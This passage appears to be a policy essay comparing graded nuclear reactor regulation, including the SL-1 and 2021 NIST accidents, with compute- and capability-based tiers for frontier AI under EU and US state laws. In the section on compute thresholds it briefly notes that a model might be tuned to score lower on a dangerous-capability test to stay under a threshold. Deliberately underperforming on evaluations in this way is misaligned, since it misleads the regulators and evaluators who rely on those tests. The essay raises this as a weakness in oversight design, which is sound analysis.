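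The company could reuse its measurements of how well the fuel retained radioactive material, but it would need a new dose analysis and probably a better barrier or a larger site. It would also need a new dose analysis if it had tested the reactor inside a strong containment building but planned to sell it without one. Radiant is testing Kaleidos inside EBR-II's old containment dome, so its commercial application will have to account for any credit the Department gave to that building.

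The NRC's guidance on the new pathway took effect on 23 November and is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the draft required a complete application but let reviewers adjust the "focus and depth" of their work where another department had already examined the design. The draft also advised companies to plan for the NRC's requirements before or during the other department's review. This is sensible because a company cannot install a missing sensor after it has dismantled its test reactor.

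### Why critics fear a lighter review

The NRC received 136 submissions on the proposal, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Supporters, including Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the usual routes slow and expensive, FedScoop reports. Opponents worried that the other departments accept different levels of risk and different containment arrangements, and that some of their data might be classified. The NRC replied that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review".

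That settles the NRC's legal duty but not how thorough its staff's review will be. President Trump's order directs the NRC to concentrate on new risks and not to revisit those the other departments have addressed. In April the agency said it expected not to repeat their technical reviews where the scope was the same. If the Department of Energy had accepted a mistaken calculation, an NRC reviewer might therefore have no reason to redo it.

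The Department also promotes nuclear power, a job that Congress separated from regulation in 1974. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* accuses the Department of cutting hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and leaving much to the discretion of the companies building the reactors. If so, two reviews with the same stated scope could differ greatly in rigour.

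Some supporters of faster licensing share part of this concern. Breakthrough Institute's *Shared Data, Independent Review* favours sharing test results but opposes letting an earlier authorisation replace the NRC's own safety findings. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which also backs the aim of the rule, argues that efficiency alone is not enough and that the NRC must visibly remain independent.

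NRC staff may now observe the other departments' reviews, ask questions and submit comments, according to E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*. They could catch a weak assumption while the company can still run another test, and would be more likely to do so if the NRC also independently repeated a few of the most important calculations, such as the fuel temperature after a loss of cooling.

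Part 57 has a similar provision on reusing federal data. A mistaken calculation that the Department had already accepted could matter more under Part 57, because a company might also use that calculation to qualify for the lighter regime.

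## How graded regulation has failed

Graded regulation puts lighter duties on operators whose reactors are judged able to do little harm. A regulator can put a reactor in the wrong class, for example by classifying it by power when the danger comes from something else. An applicant can underestimate the worst accident and so base the case for lighter duties on a wrong number. Even when the class and the calculation are right, light oversight can let the routine work of preventing accidents decay. Two accidents 60 years apart show how different these failures are.

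### SL-1, a small reactor with a large power surge

SL-1 was a small Army power plant in the Idaho desert, designed to heat and power remote radar stations in the Arctic. It produced 3 megawatts of heat. A contractor ran it for the Atomic Energy Commission, with military operators. The accident at SL-1 tests the assumption that a small reactor can have only a small accident. It is not evidence against today's licensing, because SL-1 was never a licensed research reactor and the NRC did not yet exist.

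The core had five cross-shaped control rods. The central one absorbed so many neutrons that withdrawing it alone could start a chain reaction, even with the other four fully inserted. During maintenance, the crew had to lift this rod about 4 inches by hand to reconnect it to its drive. The core would become critical at about 17 inches.

On the night of 3 January 1961, three men were reassembling the rod drives after an 11-day shutdown. One of them lifted the central rod about 20 inches, and power surged to roughly 20,000 megawatts in a fraction of a second. Some of the fuel melted and vaporised, and the steam threw the water above it against the lid so hard that the vessel jumped about 9 feet. Two men died almost at once and the third within hours.

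A chain reaction is normally controllable because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.7 percent, appear seconds late. If the excess reactivity is larger than that share, the reaction no longer has to wait for them. The time it then takes for power to grow by a factor of about 2.7 is roughly:

T = Λ / (ρ − β)

Λ is the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next, ρ is the excess reactivity and β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed. Round figures for a small water-cooled core are Λ = 0.00006 seconds, ρ = 0.022 and β = 0.007, which give T = 0.004 seconds. Power would grow by a factor of about 22,000 in 0.04 seconds unless something stopped it. The reactor's normal power does not affect this result.

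The surge released about 130 megajoules, as much heat as SL-1 would have produced in 43 seconds of normal operation. Operators could easily have removed that heat if it had been released more slowly.

The operators already knew that the reactor was deteriorating. Strips of boron, which absorbed neutrons and helped control the core, had bent and crumbled. Control rods had stuck in about one test in 40 until mid-November 1960, and in about one in eight during the last five weeks of operation. The central rod had the best record of the five, which weakens the theory that it jammed and the operator pulled too hard. Investigators never established why he lifted it so far, but they criticised the decision to keep running the reactor in this condition without a thorough review.

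The accident gave nobody off the site a dangerous dose, partly because the building kept in most of the fission products and partly because the site was in a remote desert. About 3 trillion becquerels of iodine-131 escaped. With the dilution and breathing rate used earlier for a campus TRIGA, that much iodine would give someone just behind the building about 9 rem, nine times the present criterion for research reactors. This exaggerates the likely dose, because the iodine escaped over several weeks and nobody would have stood there throughout.

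### The unlatched fuel element at NIST

NIST's 20-megawatt test reactor has 30 fuel elements. Operators refuel it about eight times a year, using long tools from above to lock each element into a grid plate. In 2021 they could not see whether the latches had closed. NRC inspectors used interviews and video to reconstruct what went wrong, and published their findings in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022).

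On 4 January 2021 the day shift latched an element correctly, then probably knocked the latch loose while checking the element's height with a gauge too imprecise to reveal the problem. The evening shift was supposed to check every latch by turning it in the locking direction. One of the two operators had never done this check or been trained in it, and the other had done it once, more than two years earlier. They worked without the written procedure, turned the tool the wrong way on every element, and bypassed a clutch designed to prevent this.

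Operators started and stopped the coolant pumps more than 40 times during this period, which probably helped move the loose element. The element ended up 3 to 4 inches too high and at an angle, with too little water flowing through it. Several training runs at 0.1 megawatts did not reveal the fault.

On 3 February the operators raised the power towards 20 megawatts. At about 17 megawatts it suddenly fell to about 10, although nobody had touched the controls. Ninety seconds later, radiation in the exhaust stack triggered an automatic shutdown. The fuel cladding had passed its safety limit of 450°C, and part of the element had melted. Inspectors later found the element's lower end almost completely blocked with once-molten material.

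### The doses stayed within the analysis

NIST's maximum hypothetical accident assumed that one whole fuel element melted. The real accident was milder, and so were the doses, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Interim Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2021201* (2021):

| | 2021 accident | Licensing analysis | Annual legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public, 400 metres away | Less than 0.5 millirem (calculated) | 7 millirem | 100 millirem |
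| Most exposed worker | Less than 1.2 rem (measured) | 4 rem | 5 rem |

The true doses were probably lower still. Federal specialists who modelled the release with more refined methods estimated a public dose of no more than 0.008 millirem. The workers' badges were contaminated and may have overstated their doses, but NIST used the higher readings.

NIST later found that three more elements were not fully latched, although they had stayed in place, which makes the margin for workers look thinner. Simple scaling of the licensing analysis suggests that if all four had come loose and melted completely, the public dose would have been 28 millirem, which is still low, and a worker's dose would have been 16 rem, more than three times the annual limit. An analysis that assumes one damaged element depends on operators not making the same mistake with several.

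### Why NIST's checks stopped working

NIST identified seven root causes, including inadequate training, weak procedures and complacency. The procedure required operators to line up the tool with a mark that did not exist on the plate above the reactor. Between 2016 and 2020 NIST had also replaced its refuelling tools with ones of different dimensions, so the height check could no longer detect a partly latched element.

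The NRC inspectors called NIST's analysis incomplete. Among other things, it did not address the lack of an effective system for recording and correcting problems. NIST's investigation discussed cases of unlatched elements from 1981 and 1993, but the inspectors learned of others from 1984, 1986, 2003, 2004, 2008 and 2009, which had little or no documentation.

NRC rules require a corrective action programme at power reactors but not at test reactors. This difference is the most direct link between the NRC's lighter rules for test reactors and the accident. A requirement might not have been enough, because NIST's managers had already failed to act on outside advice to set up such a programme. But NRC inspectors could have enforced a requirement before the fuel melted.

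The inspectors listed seven apparent violations. On 1 August 2022, NIST settled them by accepting a legally binding order that required independent assessments, a better system for resolving problems and a panel to monitor safety culture. The NRC imposed no fine and authorised a restart on 9 March 2023. Operators now check the latches with a camera inside the vessel. Thomas (2023) reported in *Watchdog Criticizes Regulators’ Oversight of Research Reactors* that NIST began restoring operations that spring. The public received almost no radiation, but the reactor, which served about 3,000 researchers a year, was unavailable to them for more than two years.

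### What NRC inspectors missed

NRC inspectors had visited NIST every year and reported no problems with fuel handling. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Oversight* (2023) found that they had watched no latch checks in the five years before the accident, although they had three to seven chances a year to see fuel being moved. On average they directly observed 14 activities a year at NIST, compared with about 37 in the NRC's guidance.

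The guidance allowed four hours to inspect fuel movement, but refuelling NIST's reactor took about 12. Inspectors had about 79 hours to check 82 requirements in the whole annual inspection of a larger reactor. One NRC official called the four-hour allowance "totally inadequate for a facility like NIST". Another said that inspectors could not have found the errors in the procedure without watching someone use it.

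Inspectors also rarely saw fuel being moved at the other four larger reactors. The NRC Office of the Inspector General says that they saw about 5 percent of fuel movements there between 2018 and 2022, but its figures show that they observed fuel movement during a visit in one of 20 combinations of reactor and year. Since the University of Missouri moves fuel about once a week, the share of individual movements that inspectors saw must be far smaller than 5 percent.

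In the NRC's *Response to the Office of Inspector General’s Special Inquiry*, staff said their own review had found no gaps in the inspection programme. They said that inspectors already had guidance to observe important work, and that university schedules change often, which makes visits hard to time. They also cited the tiny public dose as evidence of a large safety margin. They nevertheless promised better scheduling, more training and clearer guidance on following up audits, all by 31 October 2024.

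The staff are right about the public's safety margin. A low dose shows that the accident analysis was cautious enough, but it does not answer the criticism of inspections, because inspectors may still have been unable to tell whether operators were doing their checks. The claim that there were no gaps is also hard to accept, because the allotted time covered only a third of one refuelling.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Safety Inspections* (2024) covered reactors below 2 megawatts. A later status entry from the office still listed the revision of inspection guidance, due by the end of 2024, as "Partially Complete".

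### Cracked fuel and the wrong cladding

Two smaller reactors had fuel problems without a harmful release. At Aerotest, a research reactor in California, fuel elements had been getting stuck since at least 1980. The NRC opened a follow-up item on the problem in 2005 and closed it in 2007 because the company planned to replace the stuck elements. The company's records for 2007 listed 20 stuck elements and had the word "crack" beside another. By 2013 the NRC had reported 22 damaged elements.

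The NRC staff replied that swelling does not by itself meet the definition of damaged fuel, and that the cracks had released no radioactive material to workers or the public. They also disputed a charge that the company had changed its fuel between 2000 and 2010 without the proper paperwork, saying the changes dated from the early 1990s and the company had reported them. This is a fair reply to the charge about paperwork, but it does not explain why the NRC closed the item on stuck fuel before the company had replaced the fuel.

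The University of Texas at Austin ran its reactor for nine months in 2022 with two fuel elements clad in aluminium, although its licence required stainless steel. Aluminium-clad fuel needs a lower temperature limit than steel-clad fuel, but the fuel was not damaged. In 2008 and 2010 the university had asked for permission to use aluminium-clad fuel, and the NRC had not acted on either request when the university withdrew it. The NRC still issued a notice of violation in 2023.

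### Which failure each case supports

| Case | Wrong class | Wrong accident bound | Decayed prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Shows the danger of sorting by power alone | Not established | Yes: crews ran a reactor with known faults |
| NIST | No: it was already in the strictest non-power class | No: doses stayed below the analysis | Yes |
| Aerotest | No evidence | Not tested, because there was no harmful release | Yes |
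| University of Texas | No evidence | The fuel was outside approved conditions, but nothing failed | Yes |

SL-1 is only limited evidence about classification, because nobody had given it lighter requirements under a system like the NRC's. Its design let one worker cause a massive power surge, and no rule based on thermal power would have revealed that flaw. American research reactors must now be able to stay shut down with their most effective control rod fully withdrawn.

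NIST's accident is stronger evidence that prevention can deteriorate even when the accident analysis is correct. It also exposes a weakness in the NRC's newer way of classifying reactors. An accident dose of 7 millirem is far below the 1 rem criterion, so a reactor with complicated refuelling and a recent fuel melt could look like a candidate for the more lightly regulated class. However, the criterion may apply closer than 400 metres, and the Commission can override the result.

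Neither a better dose model nor a stricter licensing class would have prevented the accident. The NRC could keep the simple accident analysis for such a reactor and still spend more time watching its operators.

### What a low accident count can prove

Serious accidents at research and test reactors are rare, but there have been others besides those at SL-1 and NIST. A fuel element melted at Westinghouse's test reactor in Pennsylvania in 1960. In 1983 a power surge killed an operator at RA-2, an Argentine facility that normally ran at almost no power.

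Suppose that 30 reactors each ran for 60 years without seriously harming the public. That makes 1,800 reactor-years. The highest yearly accident rate, p, that would still leave a 5 percent chance of such a clean record is given by:

(1 − p)^1,800 = 0.05

The answer is about 1 in 600. The record would therefore be good evidence that the 30 reactors don't have an accident every few years, but it could not rule out one every 20 years. It would also combine very different reactors. Tate's *NRC Response to the Event* counts only five operating American research reactors that produce 2 megawatts or more. Most of the experience comes from the small ones, and it is the least relevant to a reactor like NIST's.

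Counting harm to the public would also miss the 2021 accident at NIST's reactor. The reactor had run since 1967, and in 2019 NIST's own auditors called the organisation "fortunate" not to have had a recent major safety incident. Minor faults happen more often than accidents, so reviewers can measure them sooner.

### Warning signs a reviewer could check

Records of near misses are a good place for a reviewer to start. NIST's logs for 27 refuellings between 2016 and 2020 recorded partly latched elements four times and the use of a special tool to deal with them more than ten times. NRC inspectors reviewed these logs and reported no findings. At every visit, a reviewer could count such events and ask for an explanation if the number has risen, as it did with SL-1's sticking rods.

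Repeated audit findings are another sign. In 2012 an IAEA team advised NIST to develop a corrective action programme, update its procedures and assess its safety culture. Audits in 2014, 2017 and 2019 raised many of the same issues. A reviewer should check that the owner has finished the work before closing a finding. This check would also have helped at Aerotest.

Some problems can be seen only on the reactor floor. A reviewer could ask the operators to carry out a safety check with the actual tools and written procedure, and ask when each of them last did it. NIST's shift pattern had the same crews doing the same jobs every cycle, so some crews rarely practised refuelling. After any change of equipment, the reviewer could also ask which safety checks depend on the old equipment's dimensions.

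For a new design, the most useful question may be whether one person could start a chain reaction by hand while the reactor is shut down, using a single rod, fuel element or experiment. If so, the reactor needs close attention even if its licensed power is very low.

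## Setting AI duties by training compute or capability

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to grade the duties of AI developers, and most of them started with training compute, a measure much like a reactor's thermal power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, which means adjusting its numerical settings until it fits the training data. A developer can estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take just over five weeks to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

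### How current rules sort models and developers

| Rule | What triggers the duties | What the developer must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports | The state emergency office receives reports; the Attorney General enforces the law |
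| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Same as California | Much the same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | A private auditor, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Developers' own capability thresholds | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Whatever the developer's framework demands | Mostly the developer |

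The European Union has two tiers for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. A model normally enters the lower tier if it was trained with at least 10²³ operations and can generate language, images or video (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Developers of models in this tier have duties on documentation, transparency and copyright.

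The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models or those with an equivalent impact. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations was still presumed to belong in this tier as of 27 July 2026. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The NRC has a similar arrangement for test reactors, using a calculated number that it can override.

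California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning (extra training for particular uses) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Every developer of such a model must publish a short report on release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The report covers such things as languages and intended uses, but need not mention any safety test.

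Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised. Revenue is a fair guide to what a company can afford but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, much like the cost test that separates commercial reactors from research reactors. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could raise $5 billion from investors and train the most capable model in the world while owing only the lighter duties.

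Legislators had planned a broader law. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the changes they made in response to opposition included dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold.

New York's law also became narrower. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments in March 2026 replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue test, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. JD Supra reports that the original law also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended definition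 excludes them.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the items listed for the statement are names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and no official has to find that the model is safe. The Department of Financial Services could ask for more, since it has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

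Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from self-reporting to verification, but the auditor's task is fairly narrow. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, and on the state of its internal controls. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework.

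The three states leave the most important classification of models to the developers. Each large developer must define capability thresholds, which are the points at which a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, and explain what protections it applies. For example, it might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs much stronger protection against theft. Such a threshold measures the hazard more directly than a count of operations does. But the developer chooses the threshold, usually runs the tests, and can change the threshold by publishing a justification within 30 days.

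*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the top three AI companies have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. It also notes that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. By contrast, the NRC must find that even a 5-watt reactor provides adequate protection before it can run.

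### The case for tiers and for a common minimum

Compute is easy to calculate, and Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. A developer who used less compute to stay under a threshold would generally get a weaker model, whereas one trying to stay under a capability threshold might just tune the model to score lower on a particular test. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler roughly estimated in 2024 that renting the computers cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

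Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter. Compute predicts a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They would therefore have developers notify the government and test any model above a compute threshold, with the necessary protections determined from the test results.

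Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks the links are too loose even for that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she gives too little weight to the limited role of thresholds in existing rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar defence. If a threshold only decides who must register, the developer of a harmless model above it just has some unnecessary paperwork to do. This is a good answer to the worry about harmless models, but it doesn't address dangerous models that the threshold misses.

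Those missed models are the main argument for a common minimum. Even the smallest reactor needs a licence, but a developer that trains a model with just under 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the three state laws. In the IAEA's terms, the states exempt smaller models instead of grading them. Europe's lower tier is closer to grading. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

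A short set of minimum duties could require every developer of a general-purpose model to keep a record of the model's training compute, name a contact, report serious incidents and make no false statements about safety. The objection is that thousands of students and small companies would have to learn the rules for models that can do little harm. Making incident reporting the only duty that requires action would answer most of that objection, because few of these developers would ever have a serious incident to report.

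The incident rules also have a gap, even for the largest developers. In all three state texts, the theft of a model's weights (the numerical settings that make up the trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a regulator might not learn of a theft until someone misused the model. The accident at NIST's reactor shows why regulators also need reports of near misses. Operators there had found and fixed loose fuel elements for years before one melted.

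Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach suits duties that apply to a whole company, such as guarding model weights or supervising models that only its own staff use. It would do less about a small company that distils a powerful model. The states use a mixture, in which compute determines whether a developer is covered and revenue determines how extensive its duties are.

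### When the same capability needs less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, the amount needed after t years is:

C = C₀ ÷ rᵗ

C₀ is the amount needed today. For a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations:

| Time from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
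|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

The capability would drop below the American threshold almost at once, and below the European one after about 25 months at the threefold rate or 15 months at the sixfold rate.

Chips are also becoming cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together with the efficiency gains, this would cut the cost of a $70 million training run after two years to about $4 million at the threefold rate and $1 million at the sixfold rate. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments, but they suggest that many more organisations could afford such a run.

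Both efficiency rates are assumptions, because the true rate is uncertain. To measure it, researchers have to choose which capability to hold fixed and separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of better data and later fine-tuning. Progress may be quick in programming and slow in biology, and it may come in jumps. The choice of rate matters more over time, and after two years the two estimates already differ by a factor of four.

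A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but would then have many more models to oversee. Even with fixed thresholds, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that moves with the largest model, perhaps staying at a tenth of that model's compute. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it could end the duties that apply to an older model that is as capable as before.

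Regulators may also have good reason to raise a threshold, if experience shows that models just above it do little harm or if society learns to defend itself against them. Thresholds therefore need regular review. The European Commission can change its threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. The NRC's 10-megawatt limit lasted from 1958 to 2024.

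Compute used after training is harder to count toward a threshold. A developer can often get better answers from a trained model by using more compute for inference (running the model), letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, though he doubts that a model as old as GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. A threshold that counted inference would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer could not know before training.

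### How far the comparison with reactors holds

A reactor producing 1 megawatt of heat splits about a gram of uranium a day, no matter how skilled its operators are. Its power and running time therefore limit the stock of fission products that an accident could release. The SL-1 accident showed that they do not limit a sudden power surge, but engineers can calculate the possible surge separately, using the reactor's design.

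The number of operations used to train a model does not determine what the model can do. Two developers could each use 10²⁵ operations, one to train a model that forecasts the weather and the other to train a model that writes working cyberattacks. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after training, such as fine-tuning, can raise a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

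Reactors and AI models differ even more in how well their worst accident can be calculated. An applicant for a reactor licence can assume that all the iodine escapes and still calculate the dose. A reviewer of an AI model could similarly assume that criminals have stolen the weights and removed every safeguard, but would still have to estimate what the model could help them do, how many would try and how well their targets could defend themselves. There is no accepted way to combine these estimates into a worst case.

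Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas a reactor's maximum hypothetical accident gives an upper bound on the harm. If testers fail to get a model to carry out an attack, someone with better instructions or tools may succeed a month later. Distance also reduces the harm from a reactor accident, because a radioactive cloud thins out as it travels, but a copy of a model works equally well anywhere.

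Researchers who compare the two fields are often more hopeful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic" about adapting proven methods to AI, although it lists difficulties such as opaque models and unclear safety goals. One popular idea is affirmative safety, which requires developers to show that risks stay below a set limit.

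*Taking control* (2023) would prohibit AI development above a compute threshold without affirmative evidence of safety. It cites the NRC's 0.1 percent figure for cancer risk as a limit that reactor developers must prove they meet, which overstates how exact nuclear regulation is. The figure comes from a 1986 policy goal that running a nuclear power station should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of cancer death that people nearby face from other causes. A university can get a research reactor licence with a dose calculation and no estimate of added cancer deaths. *Taking control* also acknowledges that AI experts do not yet know how to show affirmative safety.

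### The case against licensing

Supporters of licensing often point to the NRC's two approvals. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that developers should make a safety case for a model's release before they start developing it. But the Atomic Energy Commission could allow construction near Detroit because engineers knew a fair amount about how that type of reactor would behave. A developer knows much less about the abilities of a model it has not trained. An early approval could sensibly cover security, planned tests and the test results that would make the developer stop, but not the safety of the finished model.

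The best argument against a full licence is that officials would have no agreed standard to apply. They might refuse models on vague suspicion or approve them because the company's documents looked impressive. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, American developers are subject to a form of licensing, but without the published reasons that an NRC applicant receives.

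Enforcement is also difficult. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that verification problems make rules on frontier AI development fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. An inspector can visit a reactor and read its power. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours an approval system, acknowledges that an AI company could secretly use a model internally or release a different model from the one regulators approved.

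For most models, the burdens of licensing could also outweigh the benefits. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation appear inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 would be too burdensome for the risks those systems posed. Models have become far more capable since then, which weakens that judgement, but the condition for when licensing is warranted still applies.

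Some proposals would have a body other than a licensing agency do the checking. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, under government supervision and with appeals to the courts. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes mandatory insurance, which the law already requires for nuclear power, to give insurers a financial reason to study the risks and demand safer designs. Insurers can't calculate the worst accident any better than regulators can, but Trout argues that they still played a useful part in nuclear power, whose risks seemed about as large and uncertain when that industry began.

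### Who should prove that a model belongs in the lower tier

The owner of a research reactor has to show that its worst accident would give a dose of no more than 1 rem. An American AI developer that uses fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training doesn't have to show anything, and it counts the operations itself. In Europe, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations must make the case for keeping its model out of the upper tier, while the Commission must find a reason to include a model below that threshold.

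Regulators can fairly ask a small developer for facts it already has, such as its compute records and the names of any models whose output it trained on. Demanding a full safety case from every small developer would be unreasonable, especially when experts cannot agree on what one should contain. Developers should have to do more when there are signs that compute understates the hazard. A developer should have to explain why lighter duties are safe if its model is within a factor of ten of the compute threshold, was trained on a regulated model's output, or matches a regulated model on tests of dangerous abilities. Outside testers should check the explanation, and the model should stay in the higher tier if serious doubts remain.

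This would roughly double the work. On the median forecasts for 2028, about 84 models would fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, in addition to the 81 above that range. A short screening test for all 84 is more realistic than a long review of each.

A model can also outgrow its tier after release. Suppose that a developer trains one with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent, according to Heim and Koessler, which would bring the total to 9.1 × 10²⁵, still below the American threshold. In the largest ordinary case they know of, it added about 14 percent, which would bring the total to just over 10²⁶. But the smaller amount might teach the model something dangerous while the larger one only improved its manners, so the total is a bad trigger for a new review. Other changes do not affect it at all:

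| Change | Effect on training compute | What could trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Usually small | The new data concern a dangerous subject, or the training weakens safeguards |
| Added tools, such as a web browser or control of other software | None | The model can act on outside systems without a person's approval |
| More inference | None | Users can spend far more per task than the testers did |
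| Wider deployment | None | User numbers pass a set level, the model enters critical services, or the developer publishes the weights |

California requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model, so a small company that removes the safeguards from another developer's published model appears to have no duties under the law.

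Heim and Koessler recommend retesting models periodically and whenever a developer creates a new model family, but not after every minor change. Research reactor owners similarly evaluate small changes themselves and ask the NRC to approve larger ones. An AI developer could log every change, run a short set of tests, and order a full review if the results moved towards a capability threshold. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to complete the full review before release, because it cannot take the weights back if it later finds that the model belonged in the higher tier.
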